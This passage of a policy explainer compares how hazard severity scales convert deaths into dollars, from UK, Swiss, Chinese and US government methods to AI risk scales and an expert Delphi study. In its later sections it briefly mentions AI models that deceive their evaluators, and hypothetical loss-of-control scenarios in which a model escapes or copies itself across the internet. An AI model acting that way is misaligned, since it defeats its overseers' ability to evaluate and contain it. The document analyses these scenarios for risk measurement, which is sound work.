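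As under SB 53, different kinds of harm are not added together. A fire that could put three people in hospital and destroy $9 million of equipment is critical, as it would be with either harm alone.

The 2012 edition raised the threshold for a catastrophic loss to $10 million, from $1 million in the 2000 edition. Prices rose by only about a third between the two editions, so inflation explains little of the increase. The department mentioned the higher dollar values in its foreword without explaining them. The change also raised the implied dollar value of a death tenfold, to a figure close to the $9.1 million that the Department of Transportation calculated for the same year.

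The top category has no upper limit, so the death of one pilot and the sinking of a ship with 300 sailors are both catastrophic. This suits an engineer who must prevent both and uses the category and the likelihood to determine how senior an official must accept the risk. But it helps little in deciding whether to spend the next million dollars on ejection seats or hulls.

China's scale distinguishes among larger accidents. A 2007 State Council regulation grades workplace accidents by deaths, serious injuries and direct economic losses, and the most severe of the three again determines the grade.

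| Grade | Deaths | Serious injuries | Direct losses (yuan) | Who investigates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Under 3 | Under 10 | Under 10 million | County |
| Larger | 3–9 | 10–49 | 10 million to 50 million | City |
| Major | 10–29 | 50–99 | 50 million to 100 million | Province |
| Particularly major | 30 or more | 100 or more | 100 million or more | State Council |

In each of the top three grades, the minimum loss divided by the minimum number of deaths is between 3.3 million and 5 million yuan per death. At seven yuan to the dollar, that is about $480,000 to $710,000, less than a tenth of the American military figure. Part of the gap is because China was much poorer than the United States in 2007. A serious injury counts for between a fifth and a third of a death, whereas SB 53 counts the two equally.

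The grades also give local officials a reason to keep a reported death count at 29. The economists Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang found signs of similar manipulation in a related Chinese program, which set yearly ceilings on accidental deaths and made promotion harder for officials whose provinces exceeded them. Reported deaths often stopped just below the ceiling.

### Scores for each kind of harm

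The British government ranks the most serious dangers facing the country in a public register. It published the latest edition, the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), in July. The table shows example bands from the previous edition, the *National Risk Register* (2025). The last column shows the lowest cost at each level divided by the lowest number of deaths at that level.

| Level | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost | Implied exchange rate |
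|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, minor | 1–8 | 1–18 | Millions of pounds | £1 million |
| 2, limited | 9–40 | 17–80 | Tens of millions | £1.1 million |
| 3, moderate | 41–200 | 81–400 | Hundreds of millions | £2.4 million |
| 4, significant | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | Billions | £5 million |
| 5, catastrophic | Over 1,000 | Over 2,000 | Tens of billions | £10 million |

From one level to the next, deaths rise about fivefold and costs tenfold. The implied cost equivalent of one death therefore roughly doubles at each of the upper steps and is about nine times as high at level 5 as at level 2, so the death and cost columns can't match at both ends of the scale.

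SB 53's figures of 51 deaths and $1 billion (about £760 million at $1.32 to the pound) both fall at level 3 on this scale. The British name for that level is "moderate", while California's term is "catastrophic risk". Fifty-one serious injuries without any deaths would only reach level 2.

The National Protective Security Authority, which advises British organizations on protection against attacks, uses different bands. Its "severe" level combines 101 to 1,000 deaths or thousands of casualties with billions of pounds of economic harm, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), which drew on the Authority's scale for its own definition of severe harm. The Authority therefore puts an attack that kills 150 people at the same level as a loss of billions of pounds, while the register puts it at the same level as a loss of hundreds of millions.

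Deaths and costs are only part of the register's impact score. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* lists seven dimensions: human welfare, behavior, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. For each danger, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", score it from 0 to 5 on every dimension, and combine the results into one number.

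The published method doesn't include a formula for combining scores across the dimensions of impact. Officials score several indicators within most dimensions and enter the data into a scoring tool, according to an internal guide released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes impact as "driven by the most severe consequences", which suggests that the worst dimensions count for more than the others.

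The choice of formula can change the ranking. The table gives invented scores for three dangers and combines them in two simple ways.

| Dimension | Flood | Cyberattack | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human welfare | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Behavior | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Essential services | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Economy | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Environment | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Security | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| International relations | 0 | 2 | 3 |
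| **Average** | **2.6** | **2.6** | **3.3** |
| **Highest score** | **4** | **5** | **5** |

The flood and the cyberattack have the same average score, and the pandemic's is less than one level worse. The cyberattack's highest score equals the pandemic's because the attack cuts off essential services, even though it does far less harm to people.

Averaging also works badly when each level stands for a multiple of the one below. If only deaths and costs are scored, a disaster that kills 2,000 people and costs £5 million scores 5 for deaths and 1 for costs, an average of 3. One that kills 100 people and costs £300 million scores 3 on both, so it has the same average. But if each death counts as £2 million, the first disaster comes to about £4 billion and the second to £500 million.

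In the 2026 register, a pandemic is catastrophic, with a 5–25% chance of happening within five years. Floods are significant, with a 1–5% chance over the same period. Cyberattacks on infrastructure are moderate, with a 5–25% chance within two years. Officials use the shorter period for deliberate threats because they expect such threats to change faster.

The same rating can cover very different harms. Level 5 starts just above 1,000 deaths, while the pandemic scenario in the 2023 register involved up to 840,000. A failure of the water supply now has the same impact level as a pandemic. Officials rated the water failure minor in the 2025 register, but raised it to catastrophic after further analysis of the effects on essential services.

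The rating for cyberattacks also hides differences between attack scenarios. To protect sensitive information, the 2025 register plotted several scenarios as a single point on its chart, using their average score. If an attack on the electricity grid scored 5 and attacks on three other systems scored 3, 2 and 2, the chart would show only a moderate risk of 3, even though the grid attack was rated catastrophic. New scenarios in 2026 include separate cyberattacks on water systems and data centers. Officials rate both as moderate, with up to 200 deaths, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*.

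Like SB 53, the internal British method considers one event at a time. A fuel shortage during a snowstorm could be much worse than either event alone, but the combination has no score of its own.

### Everything in francs or dollars

Swiss officials put a price on every kind of harm instead of combining scores. The Federal Office for Civil Protection's *National Risk Analysis Methodology* (2026) covers 12 kinds, from deaths to loss of confidence in government. It values a death at 7.4 million Swiss francs (CHF), up from 6.2 million in the previous edition. It values a life-threatening injury at CHF 500,000, a serious one at CHF 50,000 and a minor one at CHF 1,500.

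The table applies these prices to three invented disasters. Amounts are in billions of francs.

| Harm | Price | Flood | Cyberattack | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | CHF 7.4 million | 0.15 (20 deaths) | 0.07 (10) | 111 (15,000) |
| Life-threatening injuries or illnesses | CHF 500,000 | 0.02 (40 people) | 0.01 (20) | 10 (20,000) |
| Evacuation, per person per day | CHF 250 | 0.13 (500,000 days) | 0 | 0 |
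| Loss of an essential service, per person per day | CHF 500 | 0.50 (1 million days) | 3.00 (6 million) | 0 |
| Property and emergency response | Actual cost | 4.00 | 0.20 | 2 |
| Lost output | Actual cost | 1.00 | 1.50 | 30 |
| **Total** | | **5.80** | **4.78** | **153** |

The pandemic's total is about 26 times the flood's and 32 times the cyberattack's, a difference that a five-level scale can't show. The flood's ranking above the cyberattack is much less certain, because most of the cyberattack's total comes from pricing lost services at CHF 500 a day. At CHF 1,000 a day, the cyberattack would total CHF 7.78 billion and the flood CHF 6.30 billion.

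At the official values, 14,800 people losing an essential service for a day count as much as one death (7.4 million per death ÷ 500 per person per day). Most people have no settled opinion about whether that is right, and a reader who sees only the total can't tell that it depends on this ratio.

Some harms have no natural unit. For damage to Switzerland's reputation, experts choose one of eight classes, and the method assigns the damage the average value of a property loss in that class. The second class runs from CHF 50 million to CHF 150 million, with a geometric mean of about CHF 87 million (√(50 × 150)). A diplomatic embarrassment placed in this class adds as much to a disaster's total as 12 deaths.

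Between 6 and 25 experts attend each workshop, to limit the influence of any one person. For most kinds of harm, the experts write down their own estimates before discussing them, then try to agree on a figure. This makes the estimates less dependent on who speaks first, but it doesn't test their accuracy.

Switzerland uses a common unit for harm but doesn't put all hazards on one chart. The chart of frequency against total damage in the Federal Office for Civil Protection's *Risk matrix and hazard files* (2026) covers only hazards that nobody causes on purpose. For attacks, officials judge how plausible the scenario is instead of estimating its frequency. The British register puts attacks and accidents on the same chart.

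The United States has a similar system for natural hazards. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) gives every county a risk score in its *National Risk Index* (2025). In the March 2023 version, each death counted as $11.6 million and each injury as a tenth of that. A county that can expect 0.2 deaths, three injuries and $4 million of building damage in an average year would have an expected annual loss of $9.8 million (0.2 × $11.6 million + 3 × $1.16 million + $4 million). FEMA then adjusts for social vulnerability and for how well the community could recover, so a poor county can rank above a richer one with the same expected loss.

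### Ranking the smaller risk first

The military standard and the British register both combine severity with likelihood on a grid called a risk matrix. Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) proved that such grids can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

A simple version of his argument uses a grid with two levels on each axis. A hazard is high risk if its likelihood and severity are both in the upper half of their ranges, medium if only one is, and low if neither is. Suppose the largest possible loss is $1 billion:

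- Hazard A has a 60% chance of causing a $150 million loss. Its likelihood is in the upper half, so it is medium risk. The expected loss is $90 million.
- Hazard B has a 35% chance of causing a $400 million loss. Neither number is in the upper half, so it is low risk. The expected loss is $140 million.

The matrix ranks A above B, although B's expected loss is more than 50% higher. In both cases, the likelihood and the loss as a share of $1 billion add up to 0.75. Cox showed that among hazards with this property, every one that the matrix rates as medium has a smaller expected loss than every one it rates as low. A planner choosing between a medium and a low hazard from this group would do better by choosing at random than by following the matrix. The example is artificial, but more severe hazards are often less likely in practice too.

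The error occurs because the boxes are rectangular, while hazards with the same expected loss lie along a curve on an ordinary chart, and that curve passes through boxes with different ratings. Adding more levels reduces the errors but does not eliminate them.

Cox also proved that if a matrix meets a few modest conditions for consistency, no hazard in its lowest row for likelihood can get the top rating, however severe the hazard is. This is a serious limitation when ranking a very unlikely disaster that could kill millions of people.

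The British matrix has wider bands at higher levels, which helps when hazards differ enormously in scale, but it can still rank a hazard with fewer expected deaths above one with more. If deaths alone set the impact score, a hazard with a 1% chance of killing 201 people (about two expected deaths) has a "significant" impact, while one with a 5% chance of killing 200 (ten expected deaths) has a "moderate" impact. Both fall in the same likelihood band, so the first ranks higher.

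### Attackers who change their plans

Multiplying likelihood by severity has a further problem when somebody causes the harm on purpose. The Department of Homeland Security often treated the risk of terrorism as

threat × vulnerability × consequence = risk

where threat is the chance that someone attempts an attack, vulnerability is the chance that the attempt succeeds, and consequence is the harm if it does. Suppose terrorists have a 10% chance of attacking a port, a 50% chance of success, and would cause $2 billion of damage. The expected loss is $100 million. If guards cut the chance of success to 25%, the formula gives $50 million, a saving of half. But the terrorists may notice the guards and attack another port instead, where they have a 50% chance of causing $1.8 billion of damage. The expected loss is then $90 million, and the guards have saved only $10 million.

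The US National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) criticized this use of the formula. The review considered the formula a reasonable way to organize one's thinking, but objected to multiplying the three terms as if they were independent, because in terrorism they affect one another. It found the department's methods for natural disasters adequate, but not its other methods, which nobody had properly tested.

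The committee also advised against combining terrorism and natural disasters in a single measure of risk. Because so little was known about the chance of an attack, it thought the result would probably mislead people, and it recommended qualitative comparisons instead. A better value per death would not have resolved this objection, because the committee was also concerned about the evidence for likelihoods.

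### Deadly disasters and costly ones

How a severity scale combines deaths with damage matters because the deadliest disasters can be different from the costliest. The World Meteorological Organization's 2021 atlas of weather disasters lists the ten deadliest and the ten costliest from 1970 to 2019, and no disaster is on both lists. Most of the deadliest were droughts in Africa or storms in Bangladesh and Myanmar, while most of the costliest were hurricanes in the United States and the Caribbean.

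Income explains much of the difference. The economist Matthew Kahn found in 2005 that rich countries have about as many natural disasters as poor ones but lose fewer people in them. They have safer buildings and better warnings, but more expensive property to lose. Missing data may exaggerate the pattern. A 2018 United Nations report found loss figures for only 13% of disasters since 1998 in low-income countries, compared with 53% in high-income countries.

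The same mismatch appears in well-known earthquakes. The figures below are rounded from widely cited estimates.

| Earthquake | Deaths | Rank | Damage | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiti, 2010 | 222,000 | 1 | $8 billion | 5 |
| Japan (Tohoku), 2011 | 19,800 | 2 | $210 billion | 1 |
| Nepal, 2015 | 9,000 | 3 | $5 billion | 6 |
| Japan (Kobe), 1995 | 6,400 | 4 | $100 billion | 2 |
| Chile, 2010 | 550 | 5 | $30 billion | 3 |
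| New Zealand, 2011 | 185 | 6 | $15 billion | 4 |

A rank correlation measures how closely two orders agree, from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones. The squared differences between the ranks here add up to 38, which gives a correlation of −0.09 (1 − 6 × 38 ÷ 210), or almost no relationship. Six famous earthquakes are not a fair sample, so this is weak evidence about disasters in general, but it shows how much can depend on the exchange rate.

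At $10 million per death, Haiti's earthquake comes to about $2.2 trillion and the Tohoku earthquake to $408 billion. At $500,000 per death, near the low end of the rates implied by China's scale, Haiti's comes to $119 billion and Tohoku's to $220 billion. The ranking reverses at about $1 million per death, the rate implied by the American military standard until 2012.

Even in rich places, disasters that do similar amounts of damage can kill very different numbers of people. In 2017, Hurricane Harvey did about $125 billion of damage and killed about 100 people, mostly in Texas. Hurricane Maria did about $90 billion of damage, and the official estimate of deaths in Puerto Rico is nearly 3,000.

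### Planners have to choose something

Like Sunstein, defenders of these scales point out that governments have limited money, so they must somehow compare hazards. The Federal Office for Civil Protection gives this as the reason for its method. Without a scale, officials might prepare for whatever happened most recently, or for the danger whose experts argued best, and nobody could check their reasoning.

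Risk assessors can also compare hazards without combining their harms into a single total. In 2016, six years after the National Academies' review, the Department of Homeland Security asked the research organization RAND for a national risk assessment. RAND's *Homeland Security National Risk Characterization* (2018) uses a method intended to identify the greatest risks and help the department set priorities. It measures health and economic harms as separate attributes. An official can then see that one hazard kills more people and another costs more, and has to defend a choice between them openly. The disadvantage is that two officials with the same evidence can choose differently.

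The accuracy a scale needs depends on its use. The British government prepares mainly for consequences that many hazards share, such as mass casualties and power cuts, so many of its plans don't depend on whether a flood ranks above a cyberattack. The internal guide that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry released uses the matrix to decide which dangers probably need their own plan and which can share a general one. A hazard put in the wrong group may get the wrong kind of plan, but misranking two hazards that both get their own plans does little damage.

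Cox's strongest answer is that analysts often know more than the matrix shows. If they can estimate a 35% chance of a $400 million loss, they can multiply the two numbers, whereas assigning the hazard to a matrix cell discards information. But this requires such estimates, and the National Academies' committee doubted that anyone had them for terrorism.

The Swiss example suggests that a common scale can reliably rank harms only when their totals are far apart. Halving the value of a death would still leave the pandemic about 17 times as bad as the flood, so planners who disagree about that value could agree to prepare for the pandemic first. The total is not a reliable basis for choosing between the flood and the cyberattack, because a modest change in the price of a day without an essential service reverses their order.

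## Severity scales built for AI

The British and Swiss scales cover hazards that officials have planned for over many years. Researchers have also built scales for AI, which place every hazard, from biased hiring software to human extinction, on a single set of levels. Each level has several anchors, meaning the figures or examples that define it, such as a number of deaths and a sum of money.

To compare hazard domains fairly, such a scale should pass three tests:

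- The implied exchange rate between deaths and dollars stays about the same from level to level.
- Different raters put the same harm at the same level.
- The ranking of hazards survives a reasonable change in the anchors.

### From one death to 500 million

Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to estimate how likely a nuclear plant or a spacecraft is to fail, and how bad the failure would be. The PRA for AI project adapts this method and offers developers and regulators a workbook with six Harm Severity Levels. The lowest level starts at one death and the highest at 500 million.

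The death figures come from the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, 34, 55 and so on). If F(k) is the kth number in the sequence, the upper end of level n is

HSL(n) = F(8) × F(9) × … × F(n + 7)

Level 1 therefore ends at 21 deaths, level 2 at 714 (21 × 34), level 3 at 39,270 (714 × 55), level 4 at about 3.5 million (39,270 × 89) and level 5 at about 503 million (3,495,030 × 144). Each figure, rounded, is the start of the next level. The formula gives 117 billion deaths for level 6, about 14 times the world's population, so in practice that level ends at extinction.

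The designers wanted steps that grow because harm from AI could cascade through society. This justifies wide steps, but not Fibonacci numbers in particular. Multiplying by 50 each time would give a similar scale of 20, 1,000, 50,000, 2.5 million and 125 million.

The designers first set the number of deaths at each level, then estimated how much of each other harm would be equally severe. They present the columns as equivalent, which is a stronger claim than California's legislature made. The table shows the lowest figure at each level. The jobs column counts people out of work for at least a year.

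| Level | Deaths | Dollar-equivalent damage | Implied exchange rate | Jobs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | $10 million | 300 |
| 2, tragic | 20 | $200 million | $10 million | 6,000 |
| 3, severe | 700 | $7 billion | $10 million | 200,000 |
| 4, devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | $1 million | 12 million |
| 5, extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | $10 million | 15,000 |
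| 6, globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | $0.8 million | Most people can't earn a living |

SB 53's figures of 51 deaths and just over $1 billion both fall at level 2. At four of the six levels, a death counts as $10 million, within the range federal agencies use. It counts as $1 million at level 4 and even less at level 6.

The $40 billion figure at level 4 is probably missing a zero, because 40,000 deaths at $10 million each come to $400 billion. The scale's placement of Hurricane Katrina at level 3 supports this, since Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage and would be at level 4 if that level started at $40 billion.

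The jobs column contains a more obvious error. At the first four levels, it equates one death with about 300 people out of work for a year, which values a year without work at about $33,000 ($10 million ÷ 300). At level 5, the figure drops to 15,000 people, though the same ratio would give about a billion.

The missing zero can change how two risks rank. The workbook rates each risk from 0 to 9 by combining its severity and likelihood. A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $50 billion rates 6, while a 1 in 1,000 chance of 5,000 deaths rates 5, even though the two losses are equal at $10 million per death. If severity level 4 started at $400 billion, both would rate 5.

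The low rate at level 6 probably has a different explanation. At $10 million each, 500 million deaths come to $5,000 trillion, roughly ten times the wealth of the world's households. No event can destroy that much property, so a column of financial losses has to stop somewhere near $400 trillion. The heading "dollar-equivalent" makes this explanation less certain, since it could include the value of lives, in which case the world's wealth would set no limit. Either way, the low rate should rarely affect a comparison, because a loss of $400 trillion would mean the collapse of the world economy, which would probably kill hundreds of millions of people.

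PRA for AI lists version 0.9.1-alpha of the workbook, from November 2024, as its current release. Its list of planned updates includes more detail on hazards and capabilities but doesn't mention the severity figures.

With the zero restored, the scale has a stable exchange rate between deaths and dollars up to level 5, and its wide steps make rankings fairly robust. Halving the value of a death to $5 million would halve every dollar anchor, but a hazard would move up only if its loss was already within a factor of two of the next level. If as many hazards cost between $10 billion and $20 billion as between $20 billion and $40 billion, and so on, about one in six of those at level 3 would move (ln 2 ÷ ln 57). But the steps are so wide that level 5 includes both a disaster that kills 4 million people and one that kills 400 million.

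### What 272 experts expected

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate how severe 24 AI risks would be on a five-level scale. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

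For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among the five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. The question, as MIT FutureTech reproduces it, asked how likely each level of harm was over the next five years under "business as usual", meaning that organizations and governments add no new measures against AI risk. A second version assumed they would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. The panel's probability of catastrophe is the average number of points the experts gave to the catastrophic level.

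Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With pragmatic efforts, five risks stayed above 10%, and none fell below 5%. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
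| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

Saeri and colleagues warn that they didn't estimate the combined probability of at least one catastrophe. It would be 85% if 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent (1 − 0.9^18), but the risks overlap and probably share causes. For example, one engineered virus could count as a catastrophe under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

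The panel may also have been unusually worried. Some experts nominated themselves, and 163 of the 826 whom the researchers invited directly or through colleagues took part. The researchers acknowledge that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasting do.

### A million deaths or $100 billion

The study's scale has ten columns, including physical harm, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms. It draws on severity scales that the researcher Simon Mylius published in 2024 and on *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, a framework by Mia Hoffmann and Heather Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The CSET framework sorts harms into types but lists severity as a feature to add later.

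The table shows the columns for physical harm and financial loss. The last column gives each level's lowest loss divided by its lowest number of casualties.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Implied exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | None |
| Minor | Worse injuries, but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | None |
| Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | $1 million |
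| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | $1 million |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more | $100,000 |

The scale's exchange rate between deaths and dollars falls by a factor of ten at the point on which the study's main finding depends. At the Transportation Department's value of $14.2 million per death, a million deaths come to $14.2 trillion. That is 142 times the financial anchor of $100 billion, which equals about 7,000 deaths. The scale also puts SB 53's two figures in different categories, since 51 deaths are "substantial" and a loss of just over $1 billion is "severe".

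The financial anchor was originally even lower, at $10 billion, or $10,000 per death. Six experts who tested the survey while thinking aloud found this too low, because some risks already cause more damage than that in a year. The researchers raised it to $100 billion but left the level below unchanged. A loss of $50 billion therefore fits neither level, and an expert who expected one had to round down to "severe" or up to "catastrophic".

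Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the anchors at each level might not be equivalent, and that experts may have concentrated on whichever harms were easiest to quantify. They give the example of permanent authoritarian rule, which shares the top level with a million deaths but might be closer in severity to 100 million. That error would have the opposite effect from the financial one, making a political catastrophe look less serious than the experts thought it was.

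A low dollar anchor can reverse the ranking of two risks. Suppose an expert measures AI-enabled fraud by money lost and engineered viruses by deaths. Over five years, the expert gives fraud a 15% chance of costing more than $100 billion and a 0.5% chance of costing more than $14.2 trillion. The expert gives a virus a 10% chance of killing more than 7,000 people and a 4% chance of killing more than a million.

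| Anchors for "catastrophic" | Fraud | Virus | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million deaths or $100 billion (the study's) | 15% | 4% | Fraud |
| 1 million deaths or $14.2 trillion | 0.5% | 4% | Virus |
| 7,000 deaths or $100 billion | 15% | 10% | Fraud |

The expert's beliefs are the same in every row. The last two rows also use the same value per death, but their rankings differ because fraud is more likely than a virus to pass a low threshold and less likely to pass a high one. Keeping the value per death fixed is therefore not enough to make a ranking reliable.

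The distortion shrinks if the expert also considers an outbreak's economic cost. A virus that killed 100,000 people would probably cause well over $100 billion in economic damage, so it too would count as catastrophic. The low dollar anchor can therefore raise the ratings of deadly risks, but only among raters who think about costs.

The low dollar anchor may help explain why so many risks other than weapons and dangerous capabilities passed 10% in the study. Inequality and unemployment, for example, stayed at 11% even with pragmatic efforts. If a million workers each lost $50,000 a year for two years, the total loss would be $100 billion, which is on the same level of the scale as a million deaths. The anchor is unlikely to explain why weapons and dangerous capabilities came near the top, since mass deaths are the obvious worry there.

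### What raters count

The experts' written comments suggest they used the scale differently. One wrote that worldwide losses from scams were "well above the catastrophic $20B level". The scale has no $20 billion level, but $20 billion a year for five years is $100 billion, so this expert was probably adding up yearly losses. Someone who took "catastrophic" to describe a single event would have given scams a much lower rating.

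Other experts started from non-financial harms. One judged disinformation mainly by the column on democratic norms, because it seemed most relevant. Another gave almost no points to the lowest levels for disinformation because propaganda in the war in Ukraine had already led to deaths.

A third expert asked whether to count all the deaths that result from using a tool or only those that a realistic alternative would have prevented. For example, some versions of the formula doctors use to estimate kidney function make certain patients look healthier than they are, so fewer of them get transplants. If the alternative is an expensive test that these patients couldn't get, the formula might be responsible for few extra deaths.

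Experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophe was. Some of this disagreement must be about the future, but some may come from reading the scale differently, and the published averages don't show how much comes from each. A researcher could check by giving raters descriptions of past events with known tolls and asking them only to rate each event's severity. If half called a $60 billion fraud wave catastrophic and half called it severe, they would be disagreeing about the scale, since they would all have the same facts.

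MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to read reports of AI incidents and rate the harm on a similar five-level scale. The tracker began with ten types of harm based on CSET's work, to which MIT added measurable criteria, and now has 13, including psychological harm. Using one system for every report should remove differences between human raters, but any mistake in how it interprets the scale will affect every rating.

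The tracker also rates each incident separately, so it leaves out harm that builds up over many events, such as the loss of jobs to automation. The 40,000 frauds described earlier, at $30,000 each, are individually "minor" in the Delphi study's financial column, but together they come to $1.2 billion, which is "severe". Someone comparing a severity rating in an incident database with one from the expert survey would first need to know whether each rating covers a single event or the total from related events.

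### Which rankings hold up

Even with the anchors fixed, how risks compare in the Delphi results depends on whether a reader uses average severity or the chance of catastrophe. Competitive dynamics and dangerous capabilities have the same average severity, 3.49, but their chances of catastrophe differ by about five percentage points. As with the British scores, averaging the levels hides how much worse the top one is. An expert who splits the points equally between "minor" and "catastrophic" gives the same 3.5 average as one who splits them equally between "substantial" and "severe", but only the first assigns any chance to catastrophe.

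The five-point gap is also uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals run from 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities and from 12.0% to 21.6% for competitive dynamics, so they overlap considerably.

In a separate question that did not use the severity scale, each expert could choose up to three of the 24 risks as top concerns. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, and power centralization came second, with 23.5%. Both also rank near the top for severity, so their high severity ratings don't seem to depend only on the scale's anchors. Overreliance on AI ranked 8th as a concern but 20th for severity. This difference may reflect harms that the scale leaves out, or it may arise because all the experts voted on top concerns while only those with relevant expertise rated severity.

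Comparisons with outside forecasts have the same problem with anchors. Saeri and colleagues say the panel's judgments are broadly within a factor of ten of estimates on forecasting platforms. They cite a question on one such platform, Metaculus, about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss. That pairing implies $200 million per death, which is 2,000 times the rate at the top of the Delphi scale. Because the two thresholds cover such different events, even close agreement between the probabilities would be weak evidence that the panel was well calibrated.

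The study also asked experts to rate AI welfare, meaning possible harm to AI systems themselves, but the scale had no column for it. Every column concerned people, their institutions or the environment. Experts were told to adapt the human rights column, and many found this difficult. The researchers left AI welfare out of the main charts and cautioned that its low rating doesn't mean the experts thought it unimportant.

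### Loss of control on a dollar axis

Like the Swiss method, a playbook on loss of control by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, measures harm in money. The playbook plots 12 scenarios from the literature by severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop). It uses economic impact as a proxy for both, on arbitrary axes from 0 to 100.

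The plot informs three degrees of loss of control:

- **Deviation** causes some harm but falls short of the economic threshold for a national-level event in the US government's Strategic National Risk Assessment.
- **Bounded loss of control** does great damage and is hard to contain, but people can still contain it.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and ends in human extinction.

The lowest boundary is somewhat imprecise because the 2011 public summary of that assessment set different thresholds for different hazards. A hurricane or an earthquake had to cause $100 million in losses, while a cyberattack on data had to cause $1 billion. A model that caused $500 million in damage would meet the first threshold but not the second.

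The dollar value assigned to each death can also greatly change a scenario's position on a dollar axis. If a model's escape killed 10,000 people and destroyed $5 billion of property, the total cost would be $15 billion at $1 million per death and $147 billion at $14.2 million. The choice hardly matters for extinction, which would be at the top of an axis that stops at 100 with either value.

Using cost for both axes can also hide how hard an event is to stop. Suppose one model closes several ports for a week, at a cost of $20 billion, and another copies itself across the internet and causes $1 billion of damage a year for 20 years. The total cost is the same, so both events would occupy the same point on the plot, even though the second is very hard to stop.

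Some scenarios can't be given a usable dollar value. Stix and colleagues exclude the gradual disempowerment of humanity, in which people lose influence over their future, because it is too uncertain for their method. An economy could keep growing while this happened, so a measure based on economic damage might not detect it.

The paper does not claim much precision. Its boundaries are meant to give intuitions, and it doesn't estimate how likely any scenario is. The plot can distinguish a costly malfunction from the end of humanity, and that distinction hardly depends on the dollar value assigned to a death. But the plot can't show that a scenario at 60 is twice as bad as one at 30.

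### Separate thresholds for each domain

Raman and colleagues recommend thresholds for particular kinds of risk rather than a standard severity scale, and they work through three cases: CBRN weapons, models that deceive their evaluators, and misinformation. They want developers to add qualitative judgments where numbers are inadequate and to leave a margin of safety for errors.

Their advice also helps with the question about kidney tests. They ask developers to compare each risk with a suitable base case to tell a minimal increase from a substantial one. Suppose criminals would steal $80 billion over five years without AI and $110 billion with it. The total passes the Delphi study's $100 billion anchor, but AI is responsible for only $30 billion. Two raters who agree on the facts could still choose different levels if one counted the total and the other the increase.

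Thresholds for each domain avoid an exchange rate between deaths and dollars, but raters still have to interpret them the same way. Raters can easily disagree about a phrase such as "substantial increase" unless the developer says how large an increase it means and over what period.

A regulator could combine the two approaches. Besides its overall ratings, the workbook from PRA for AI reports results under separate headings, including critical infrastructure failure, governance breakdown and the collapse of public health. The regulator could set a limit under each heading and use the common levels only to decide which hazards to examine first. An error in the dollar value assigned to a death might then change the order in which hazards are examined, but it couldn't make a dangerous model acceptable by letting a low risk of financial loss offset a public health risk.
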